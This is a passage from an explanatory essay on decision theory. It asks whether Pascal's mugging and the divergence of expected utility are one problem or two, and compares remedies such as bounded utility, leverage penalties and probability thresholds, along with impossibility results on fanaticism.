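So the St. Petersburg mugging works on this agent only if it finds a huge prize more credible when coin flips determine it than when the stranger promises it. That may be reasonable, because liars can name any number they like. A huge promised number is therefore a sign of lying, while a number that results from coin flips is not. An agent that doubts large promises only for this reason will buy the game. If it doubts that anyone could provide so much utility, it will refuse the game too.

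Some agents that seem to have only the divergence problem can also be mugged if the mugger can promise a gamble, which weakens the claim that the two problems are independent. Ord's method does not protect these agents, because under it a fixed chance p of the whole game is worth p × ω, which is more than 5 for every positive real number p.

### Agents with a universal prior

The agent that expects large offers to be rare cannot have a universal prior. It gives offer n a probability of 2^-n, so it expects offer number 2^1000 with probability 2^-(2^1000). But a program can specify this number briefly, by raising 2 to the power of 1,000. If the rest of the program, including the stranger who makes the offer, takes c bits, a universal prior gives the offer a probability of at least about 2^-c/1,000. The offer is worth 2^1000 utils once heard. By the same reasoning, offer 2^k adds at least about

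2^-c × 2^k/k

to the sum. These terms grow without limit as k increases, so the sum diverges.

This argument applies to any list of offers in which a program can find, for any given amount, an offer worth more. For each whole number m, a program can search the list for an offer worth at least m^2 utils once heard, and then have the stranger make it. As with the programs that search for a universe with utility above n^2, the terms grow in proportion to m, so the sum diverges. For priors that fall more steeply, the program can replace m^2 with the outputs of other programs, as in de Blanc's proof. Under a universal prior, being open to mugging at every price therefore implies divergence if a program can find the offers.

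That proviso is easy to meet, since a mugger also needs some method of finding a large enough offer. If utility is unbounded but uncomputable, there might be offers worth any amount that no program can find, but the mugger could not calculate them either. The bounded agent is an exception, because a search for an offer worth more than 10^30 utils would never end. This agent can therefore have a universal prior and a finite expected utility and still be vulnerable to muggers.

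A universal prior also rules out an agent that has only the divergence problem, if the agent's utility function is computable. Before the stranger speaks, promises have no minimum probability, because longer promises need longer programs. Once the stranger has named a number, every remaining hypothesis must predict those words, whether the stranger is honest or lying. A program that also predicts delivery needs one more instruction to find an outcome worth at least the promised amount and provide it if the agent pays. This instruction takes a fixed number of bits, d, however large the promise. The probability of delivery, given the offer and payment, is therefore at least about 2^-d. If d is 1,000, any promise above about 5 × 10^301 utils has an expected value greater than the price, and the stranger can name a number that large in a few symbols.

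Branwen hoped that program length might justify a probability that falls in proportion to the reward. A number such as 3^^^^3 is short in our usual notation but very long in some other languages, and Branwen guessed that its average length over all languages is 3^^^^3 bits. Even if that were true, a program of N bits has a probability of 2^-N, which falls far faster than 1/N. An agent also has to use a particular language, and the choice of language changes each probability by at most a fixed factor.

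An agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function therefore has both problems. Of the four agents below, only the one with bounded utility could have a universal prior and a computable utility function.

| Problem | The agent's beliefs | Is a promise worth more than 5 utils? | Sum before the offer | Possible with a universal prior and computable utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
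| Mugging only, bounded utility | No outcome is worth more than 10^30; a promise of 10^25 has probability 10^-15 | Yes, this one is worth 10^10 | Finite | Yes |
| Mugging only, unbounded utility | The stranger makes offer n with probability 2^-n, promises 4^n and delivers with probability n/4^n | Yes, from offer 6 onwards | 2 | No |
| Divergence only | A payoff of 2^n has probability 2^-n | No single prize is, but the whole game may be | Infinite | No |
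| Neither | A payoff of 2^n has probability 4^-n | No, the best is worth 1/2 | 1 | No |

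## Whether the same remedies cure both

If the mugging and the divergence of expected utility are one problem, a remedy for one should cure the other. A remedy that works on only one of them therefore suggests two problems. A remedy that works on both is weaker evidence that they are the same, because one remedy can cure two separate problems. A remedy can also cure a mild case of a problem and fail in a severe one, so it matters why a remedy works as well as whether it does.

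### Limits on utility

The simplest of de Blanc's suggestions was a bounded utility function, which always makes the sum converge but gives less protection against a single offer. If no outcome is worth more than M and the agent's present position counts as zero, the agent gains at most p × M − c by paying c for a promise that has probability p of being kept. It therefore refuses any offer with a probability below c/M, but a more credible mugger may still succeed. Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10^16 and values his wallet at one happy day. A limit of 10^16 happy days, about 27 trillion years, is low enough to protect him, but with a limit of 10^30 days he still pays.

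Alice Blair (2025), in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, says that a mugger can't exploit an agent with bounded utility, but this is true only if the bound is low enough. A commenter asked Blair how anyone would find the bound. The commenter said that a bound of practical size looks like scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about as much for 2,000 victims as for 200,000, and that a bound so large it needs Knuth's up-arrow notation makes no practical difference. Blair replied that the bound was very high, somewhat above the best future Blair hopes for. A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* also noted that the mugging still works if the bounds are wide enough.

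A limit doesn't have to be a sudden cut-off. One commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post by Kaj Sotala, sketches a function that is almost linear for small numbers and levels off for large ones. For n happy lives, it is very nearly

(1/h) × tanh(h × n),

where tanh is a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and h is a tiny number. If h is 10^-12, the limit is a trillion.

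| Happy lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million |
| 1 trillion | about 0.76 trillion |
| 10 trillion | almost 1 trillion |
| 3^^^3 | almost 1 trillion |

To this agent, a promise of 3^^^3 lives is worth a ten-thousandth of a life at odds of 1 in 10^16 and a thousand lives at odds of 1 in 10^9.

The main drawback of bounding utility is that very large gains hardly count. This agent would rather have a guaranteed trillion lives than a 75% chance of 3^^^3. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen imagines an immortal agent that reaches its utility limit, finds every further act worthless and starves. An agent whose utility only approaches its limit would not do this, since more is always at least slightly better. A reader of Sotala's post worried that an agent with bounded utility might prefer curing a million cancer patients and receiving a dollar to curing a million and one.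 Another reader answered that if the agent totals the value of each outcome before applying the limit, its ranking of outcomes stays the same and only its choices between gambles change.

Another drawback is that the value of helping someone now may depend on distant facts. A commenter on Blair's post calls this the "Egyptology objection" and cites the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Under the function above, if 10 trillion happy lives have already existed, one more adds less than a hundred-millionth of what the first added. Deciding how much to give to charity might then require research into how many people were happy in ancient Egypt. The commenter thinks this matters less when gains come in small steps and people can see them shrinking.

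Capping utility at a high limit makes expected utility converge but does not stop the mugging, which is good evidence that these are two problems. However, utility can still grow faster than probability shrinks until it nears the limit. Someone who thinks there is one problem could say that the limit removes the infinite part of that growth and leaves a long finite part.

### The leverage penalty

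Another approach is to keep utility unbounded and change the prior. LessWrong's wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging* notes that the strange results may count against Solomonoff's prior instead of the utility function. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that few people can decide the fate of many others. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turns this into a leverage penalty, which makes the prior probability of being able to affect N people roughly proportional to 1/N.

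If at most 10 decisions settle any person's fate, and at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision, then at most 100 people help to settle each fate. People who each help to settle the fates of X others can therefore make up at most 100/X of the population. On this argument, someone who doesn't yet know which person they are should give themselves at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

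A leverage penalty alone doesn't make the sum converge. A 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life, and so is a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, so the sum contains 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty, and says the sum should then converge.

The proof is short. Let N(h) be the number of lives that the agent's act would save if hypothesis h were true, and suppose each life is worth one unit. The prior gives h a probability of 2^-length/N(h), and the leftover probability goes to hypotheses in which the act makes no difference. Each term of the sum is then

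(2^-length/N(h)) × N(h) = 2^-length.

This is the chance that coin flips spell out the program for h. If no program is the beginning of another, a sequence of flips can spell out at most one program, so these chances add up to at most 1. The expected utility is therefore at most one life.

Every hypothesis still has a positive probability and utility is unbounded, but De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because no program can compute a positive lower bound on all the probabilities. The same is true of the suggestion to divide each hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts.

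The penalty covers only the lives that the agent can affect, so hypotheses that describe vast populations beyond its influence carry no penalty. If the agent's utility includes those lives, its total expected utility still diverges. But those lives add the same amount whether the agent pays or refuses, so they cancel if it compares the two acts one hypothesis at a time.

For a single offer, suppose the mugger's story takes k bits to describe and involves N lives. If the evidence is L times more likely when the story is true than when it is false, the offer is worth about

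N × (L × 2^-k/N) = L × 2^-k lives.

N cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If the story takes 100 bits to describe and the mugger's word raises its odds tenfold, the offer is worth about 10^-29 lives.

Strong evidence can still make the offer worth taking. When the mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* opens a gap in the sky, Yudkowsky puts the strength of the evidence at a billion to one. Paying is then worth a billion lives without a complexity penalty, or about a thousand if the mugger's story has a complexity of 20 bits. The sum remains finite because evidence with a prior probability of one in a billion can multiply the sum by at most a billion. The agent hands over $5 while putting its chance of doing any good at roughly 1 in 3^^^3. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, but notes that the agent at least responds to the strength of the evidence.

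His more serious objection is that an agent with the penalty would have to disbelieve good physics because its consequences were too important. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data, and they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive now could affect whether that happens, so the penalty gives the equations a prior probability of around one in a googolplex. No one could take in enough data to overcome a prior that low.

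The problem doesn't arise for stakes of an ordinary cosmic size. If the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability that the 100 billion humans so far would decide the fate of that life at about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes take in about a million bits a second. This also answers Branwen's complaint that the penalty makes it absurdly unlikely that people today can do anything about global warming, since odds of one in a trillion take only 40 bits to overcome.

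For larger stakes, Yudkowsky says that if the sky really opened, he would reconsider his prior instead of just updating it. In *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2025 LessWrong post, mhampton doubts that this is principled, since the evidence could be a hallucination. It is also doubtful that anyone really assigns probabilities as low as 1 in 3^^^3. Suppose the mugger, after opening the sky, adds that if the story is true, a certain horse will win tomorrow's race. Most people would then give the horse better odds, but someone who still thought the story almost infinitely unlikely would have no reason to.

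The proof also assumes that utility grows no faster than the number of lives. If N lives were worth N^2, each term would be N × 2^-length, and the sum would diverge again. A penalty based on the number of people also doesn't affect Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. The penalty would have to count days to cover this case, on the grounds that few days in such a long life could decide all the others.

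Many people's preferences are not linear in lives. Given a choice between a certain civilisation of 10^100 happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of extinction, most would take the certain one, even though the gamble is ten times better in expectation if utility is linear in lives. If someone refuses the mugger because they don't value lives linearly, a limit on utility explains the refusal without any extraordinary beliefs about their own influence.

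The combined penalty makes probability fall as fast as the number of lives grows. This makes the comparison between paying and refusing converge, and it also justifies refusing a mugger who offers only his word. Because both results have the same cause, they support the view that the two problems have a common source.

### Penalties for long computations

A related remedy lowers the probability of programs that take a long time to run. Suppose the prior divides each program's weight of 2^-length by the number of steps the program needs to produce an outcome. If a program has to simulate people one at a time, N lives take at least N steps. Each program then contributes at most 2^-length lives to the expected value, so the sum is at most 1, as it is with the leverage penalty. If the program for a promise of 3^^^3 lives is k bits long, the promise is worth at most 2^-k lives unless the mugger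 provides strong evidence.

This works only if good outcomes take time to compute in proportion to their value. An agent might instead care about a number on a screen. A program can display 10^18 by writing 19 digits, so if each digit costs one step, the penalty is a factor of only 19. For any whole number m, a program of about log m + c bits can display 10^m. Its term in the sum is about

10^m × 2^-c/(m × (m + 1)),

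which grows without limit as m increases. The sum diverges, and a mugger can win by promising a number with enough digits. De Blanc's theorem doesn't cover this prior, because no program can put a limit on how long other programs take to halt, but the sum diverges anyway.

So a penalty per simulated person solves both problems, but a penalty per digit doesn't solve either of them. This again suggests that the problems are linked, because the result in each depends on whether the penalty grows as fast as utility.

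A prior that favours fast programs is biased towards small worlds. A program that simulates the Earth and fakes the light from distant galaxies finishes much sooner than one that simulates the galaxies too. Evidence can overcome a leverage penalty but not this bias, because both programs predict the same telescope images. A commenter on Blair's post called a prior that penalises big things and large numbers "very strange". Whether distant galaxies are real may not matter for most decisions, but it would matter to an agent deciding whether to send spacecraft to them.

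### Ignoring small probabilities

Instead of changing the prior, an agent could ignore any outcome whose probability is too low. Hiller and Hasan list Bradley Monton (2019) among several philosophers who discuss this approach.

Sotala proposes that people ignore the chance of a deal paying off if they would expect less than one payoff from all the deals of that kind they could accept in a lifetime. He imagines a promise of 10^100 happy lives with a probability of 10^-21. Someone who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and have about 2 chances in a trillion of ever being rewarded.

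Ignoring every outcome below any fixed probability makes the expected utility sum finite. If the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, at most 10 billion outcomes are left, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Bostrom's Pascal also keeps his wallet under this threshold, because he gives the mugger a 1 in 10^16 chance of keeping his promise. He could still hand it over to a mugger he gave a 1 in a billion chance, so the threshold doesn't block every offer that might seem absurd.

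The rule depends on how the agent divides up outcomes, as the EA Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* points out. A reader of Sotala's post imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. The agent can ignore each disease taken separately, even though together they make it more likely than not that the agent will fall ill. Hiller and Hasan's mugger similarly points out that Pascal could be knocked out at any of countless instants, each with a negligible probability. If the agent describes every outcome in enough detail, it may ignore everything that could happen.

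One reply is to apply the threshold to levels of utility instead of separate outcomes. The agent finds a level so high that its chance of doing better is below the threshold, and counts anything better as equal to that level. It does the same for losses. How outcomes are divided then no longer matters, and the expected utility is still finite. In the St. Petersburg game with a threshold of 2^-30, prizes above 2^30 count as 2^30, so the game is worth 31. In effect, this limits utility, and the limit depends on the agent's beliefs.

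People who ignore probabilities below a threshold can also be exploited. Branwen describes a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer the friend a penny whenever a twenty-sided die lands on 1 to 19, in return for a "bazillion" dollars if it lands on 20. The friend sees no risk and agrees, but after 14 rolls has probably lost everything. Similarly, people who ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk will gladly join the "Inverse Lottery" suggested by Sotala's reader, in which 10,000 people take tickets. All but one receive $1, and the last must pay $20,000, so the organiser makes $10,001.

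Sotala's rule reduces this danger for bets that people make often, because the threshold falls as the number of opportunities rises. But he admits that a threshold of one expected occurrence in a lifetime is probably too high, since people might then stop wearing seat belts. He would let the threshold depend on how cautious someone is, but can't say how to set it. One reader objected that a lower threshold merely defines the mugging away. The same reader noted that behaviour would change suddenly at the threshold. Someone who expects to live 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that strikes every 80.01 years but devote their life to preventing one that strikes every 79.99. Another reader answered that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so concern should fade gradually.

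*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* adds that a lifetime is the wrong measure for people who want to help others, because a long-shot bet taken by each generation may eventually pay off for someone. The post also reports a different approach by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020), which starts from uncertainty about how much value the world will contain whatever one does. If that uncertainty is large enough, it can outweigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Tarsney suggests a practical threshold of around one in a billion, below which people may refuse long shots but don't have to.

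Ignoring small probabilities removes both problems, but this is only weak evidence that they are the same, because it would also remove any other problem that depends on very unlikely outcomes.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan reject a general threshold and want to keep ordinary expected utility theory. In their dialogue, a Stranger helps Pascal by asking what might happen if he refuses. Another visitor from the Seventh Dimension might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. The Stranger's rule is that one may set aside a remote possibility someone raises if an equally likely and equally valuable possibility supports the opposite choice.

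Suppose the promised reward is worth V, the wallet is worth c, and the chance of the reward is p if Pascal pays and q if he refuses. Paying then gains him

(p − q) × V − c.

With Bostrom's figures, V is 10^18, p is 10^-16 and c is 1, so Pascal should refuse if q is within about 1% of p. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 1%, but it doesn't seem absurd to treat p and q as equal. If the mugger promised 10^30 days, q would have to be within one part in 100 trillion of p.

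For a promise of 3^^^3 lives, the two sides would have to match almost exactly, which Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect. Hiller and Hasan's Stranger grants that some possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to think either side has the greater total. A person could reasonably take that view, but an agent that calculates its probabilities from a universal prior would almost certainly find a difference between the totals.

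Under the Stranger's rule, people must still consider some small risks. When Pascal drives his car, the emissions are slightly more likely to harm the world than to improve it, so he should count that risk. But *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that strange possibilities could override ordinary decisions. Suppose a friend gives you a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of $50 million, worth $5 on average. You might be living in a simulation whose creators punish gamblers. If you take such ideas seriously enough to cancel the mugger's offer, you may also have to give up the ticket. Hiller and Hasan could reply that their rule sets strange possibilities aside in pairs, so the possibility that the creators punish gamblers should cancel the possibility that they reward them. According to the post, a reward is less plausible than a punishment, so the two would not fully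 cancel.

Cancellation can't repair the divergent sum in the same way. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal dismiss a whole series of possibilities if each has an exact counterpart on the other side. For an agent with a universal prior, the hypotheses that reward paying and those that reward refusing seem to form such pairs. But if the instruction for "refuse" is one bit longer than the instruction for "pay", each hypothesis that rewards refusing has half the probability of its counterpart. That leaves half of every term in favour of paying, and these halves also grow without limit. Even if every pair matched exactly, the total would depend on the order of the terms.

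At the end of the dialogue, Pascal considers using the idea against the St. Petersburg game. If the coin gave the same result fifty times in a row, he would suspect that he was mad or in a faulty simulation, and might think a huge prize equally likely whichever way the coin landed. If he therefore ignores every prize after the fiftieth flip, the game is worth only 50. But this works only if the chances are exactly equal for every later prize, since any fixed fraction of the remaining terms would still add up to infinity.

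So the many-muggers reply can answer Bostrom's mugger even though the sum still does not converge, and the mugging still works if utility has a high limit, which does make the sum converge. This is weaker evidence for two problems than it seems, because the reply fails against a promise of 3^^^3 lives for much the same reason that it fails to make the sum converge. In both cases, the payoffs are so large that even a tiny imbalance between the two sides matters.

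### Planning before the offer

The last remedy is to decide how to respond before meeting any muggers. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal does this and allows for mistakes in his future estimates. In the first version, he can't tell two kinds of mugger apart, and this only halves his estimate for the more honest-looking kind. Pascal points out that he would still accept an offer that seemed worth a hundred times his wallet.

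Arnauld then tries a more realistic model. Before meeting a mugger, Pascal expects the true probability that the mugger is honest to be around 10^-16, give or take a factor of 100. His estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1,000. According to Russell, Pascal should plan to divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, so he would refuse a hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one. He should multiply an estimate of 10^-20 by about 1,500, which again favours the muggers who seem least honest.

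Russell's figures seem too cautious. When Pascal estimates a probability of 10^-12, the true probability is most likely near 10^-15, but it has a small chance of being thousands of times higher than the estimate. That chance accounts for most of the average, which is about 2.6 × 10^-12. Pascal should therefore plan to raise this estimate slightly and accept the hundredfold return. The correction strengthens Russell's conclusion that allowing for mistakes changes how much the mugger must promise, but that a large enough promise still succeeds.

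Planning does nothing for the divergent sum, because de Blanc's 2009 theorem already applies to whole policies.

Planning can even undo the leverage penalty. Suppose 3^^^3 copies of you all follow the same plan, and a mugger will approach one copy and kill the others unless it pays. The chance that you are that copy is 1 in 3^^^3, but a plan to pay saves the others whichever copy he approaches. The penalty for being in a special position no longer applies, so the probability of this hypothesis depends only on the length of its program. Similar hypotheses with ever larger numbers of copies make the plan's expected utility diverge.

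In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky offers a possible answer. He suggests, with many doubts, that each possible world has a fixed amount of reality, which its inhabitants share equally. Each of the N copies then counts for only 1/N as much, and all of them together count for about one life. This would make the sum finite again, but it does so by reducing the value of each life in a crowded world, which in effect limits how much any one world can be worth.

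| Remedy | Does the sum converge? | Does it stop the mugging? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Always | Only if the limit is low enough | Very large gains hardly count |
| Leverage and complexity penalties | Yes, for lives the agent can affect, if utility is linear in lives | Yes, unless the evidence is strong | The agent must reject well-supported theories with vast consequences |
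| Run-time penalty per person simulated | Yes, if utility is linear in lives | Yes, unless the evidence is strong | A bias towards small worlds |
| Run-time penalty per digit written | No | No | A bias towards small worlds |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Yes | Yes, for odds below the threshold | Depends on how outcomes are divided, and invites exploitation |
| Many muggers | No | Perhaps, for moderate promises | Needs an almost exact balance when promises are huge |
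| Planning before the offer | No | Only for some offers | Favours muggers who seem less honest |

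## Whether unbounded preferences are the common source

Expected utility is one way to rank gambles, but both problems might begin with an agent's preferences between gambles, which are more basic. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some finite payoff at that probability is better. A fanatic about years of life would give up 100 happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough finite life, and would almost certainly die at once. The definition compares a sure good with a gamble that yields either the payoff or nothing, without using utilities or sums.

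An agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical exactly when its utility has no upper limit, since only then can a large enough payoff make up for any small probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call fanaticism "recklessness" and show that it also arises under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an alternative to expected utility theory that lets cautious people give an unlikely prize less weight than its probability. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal squares the probability of winning. The mugger's 1 in 10^16 chance of delivering then counts as 1 in 10^32, and a promise of 10^18 days is worth almost nothing. But the mugger can promise 10^34 days instead, which is worth 100 days.

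Whether a fanatic faces either problem depends on its beliefs. An agent with unbounded utility can avoid both if it assigns low enough probabilities to large payoffs. Mugging also doesn't always require fanaticism, since an agent whose utility has a high upper bound can still be mugged, though not at every price.

### Two thousand good trades

Few people would endorse fanaticism if asked outright, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on for 50,000 trades. If you accept every trade, you end up with almost no chance of any extra life. If each trade cuts the chance by 1% instead of 0.1%, 2,000 trades are enough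 to do this.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,000 | 10^2000 | about 2 × 10^-9 |

Every trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the prize by ten and removes only a hundredth of the remaining chance of winning it. But someone who accepts them all has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 540 million chance of the final prize.

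Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts all the trades, and others like them for any starting prize and any final odds. They call it timid if at some point it refuses to give up a tiny amount of probability, however large the finite prize offered in return. The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

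The argument doesn't depend on the specific numbers. Unless a theory is timid, the devil can always find a prize large enough to make up for a small loss of probability. Finitely many such trades can lead from a certain prize to a prize with any positive probability, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. The argument involves no infinite sum, because each ticket has two outcomes and the devil stops after finitely many trades. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* pointed out that Yudkowsky had made essentially the same argument in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a post that credits a comment by Wei Dai.

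Beckstead and Thomas also use a raffle to show how strange timidity is. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if the golden ticket comes up, with probability 0.1. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 lives instead, but with a 1% chance that a fault limits it to 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. By transitivity, this is better than the original machine, but a timid theory may imply that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 0.1 to 0.099.

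Timidity doesn't rule out favoring long shots either. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't quite rule out that someone forged the records. If value has an upper limit and a good past has brought the world close to it, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records were forged.

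The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replied to Beckstead and Thomas in a blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history, and that they should do so if it leads to paradox. That would deal with both the mugger and the divergent sum. But the trilemma is about which tickets are better than others, and someone facing the devil still has to either stop trading at some point or continue to the end. On Schwitzgebel's view, they don't need a principle for choosing where to stop, but the trade they refuse still looks as good as the one they just accepted.

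### A ticket better than all its prizes

Fanaticism leads to something like the St. Petersburg game even for people who never calculate an expected utility. Start with one happy year. A fanatic can find a prize such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than that year for certain, then a second prize such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on. In general, a 2^-n chance of prize n is better than prize n − 1 for certain. For someone who values every year equally, these prizes will do:

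| n | Chance | Prize n, in years | Expected value of that chance | Prize n − 1, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13.1 | 13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105.06 | 105 |

A single ticket could offer all these prizes at these chances. It never turns out worse than a ticket that offers only prize n at the same chance, so it must be at least as good. The single-prize ticket is better than getting prize n − 1 for certain, so the full ticket is too. Since this holds for every n, the full ticket is better than every prize it offers.

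This is incoherent. Suppose your ticket has just won 105 years. A fresh ticket is better than 105 years, so you would swap your winnings for one, and if you value every year equally, you would even give something up to make the swap. You would do the same if you had won 3 years or 1,681. So before the draw, you can foresee that you will give something up to exchange whatever you win for a ticket just like the one you already hold.

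*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) illustrates this with Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her another such ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undrawn, is worth more to her than $116 or any other finite sum, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had won, so staying at home would have been better in every case.

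Looking ahead doesn't always help. In a variant, the owner of the other ticket will visit Lin, tell her what her own ticket has won and then offer to swap tickets for $100. Lin knows that she will agree, whatever the result. Beforehand, she thinks paying $100 for an equivalent ticket is a bad deal, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She could have listened, refused to swap and kept the $50.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who discuss similar cases, argue that this need not be irrational, because each choice is reasonable when the person makes it and nobody can control their future self. Russell and Isaacs reply that, by the same reasoning, we would have to excuse people who violate expected utility theory in ordinary gambles with a few outcomes. Anyone who criticises those people for choosing a plan that is certain to leave them worse off should criticise Lin too.

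### The impossibility theorems

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) derives a contradiction without assuming transitivity or a utility function. It starts with a baseline outcome, X0, and an endless sequence of better ones, X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on. Each is more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a coin flip between it and the baseline is better than getting the previous outcome for certain. The proof then considers a gamble over all these better outcomes and replaces each one with a coin flip between the baseline and the next outcome in the sequence.

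| Outcome | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 |
| X1 | 1/4 | half of 1/2 = 1/4 |
| X2 | 1/8 | half of 1/4 = 1/8 |
| X4 | 1/16 | half of 1/8 = 1/16 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than the old one. But both gambles give each outcome the same probability, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

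Christiano finds the situation worse when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a gamble offers 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.13, −1.69, 2.53 and so on. If we group each gain with the loss that follows it, the gamble is a mixture of smaller gambles that are all worse than nothing. But if we set the first gain aside and group each loss with the next gain, every part is better than nothing. The sum for paying the mugger minus refusing depends on grouping in the same way, but Christiano's proof requires only preferences and the rule that a mixture of gambles better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome.

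Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind arguments for fanaticism tend to undermine those arguments. One such argument, from Beckstead and Thomas, assumes that distant galaxies we can't affect shouldn't change which act is best here. The general principle, which Russell calls Separability, is that gamble X is better than gamble Y exactly when X plus any given distant background is better than Y plus the same background. He tests it with three gambles over numbers of happy lives, whose outcomes depend on when a coin first lands heads and on one extra "bonus" coin.

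| Bonus coin | First head on flip | W | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Heads | 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

W gives a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. X and Y each give a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, which is one life fewer at the same odds, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce twice as many lives as W, so the two combinations are equally good.

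W counts as better than X because it stochastically dominates X. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Russell proves that fanaticism is false if we accept both the rule that dominant gambles are better and another plausible rule, that X is not better than Y if, no matter what we learned, X would not be better. The proof uses tickets that are better than all their prizes. But if we restrict Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it supports fanaticism instead. Russell doesn't claim to know which side is right.

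Russell and Isaacs show that avoiding Lin's troubles doesn't require bounded utility. It does rule out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last. Infinite values are still possible if they don't form such a sequence. Their example is Maggie, whose only options are the aquarium, the park and staying at home, and who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences of this kind by lists of bounded numbers, compared like words in a dictionary. No gamble is better for Maggie than all its outcomes, but she would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. Her case is closer to Pascal's wager than to the mugging, since the value at stake is infinite, but it shows that tiny chances can determine an agent's choices even when there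 is no ticket like Lin's.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, also force utility to be bounded. Savage didn't realise this when he published them. According to *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, Peter Fishburn proved it and Savage added the result to the second edition of his book. The axioms require an agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If utility had no limit, some of those assignments would be St. Petersburg games, and the agent could not rank them all without breaking an axiom.

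### Theories without infinite gambles

All these contradictions involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Someone who thinks there are two problems can therefore reject those gambles, or the axioms about them, and keep unbounded utility.

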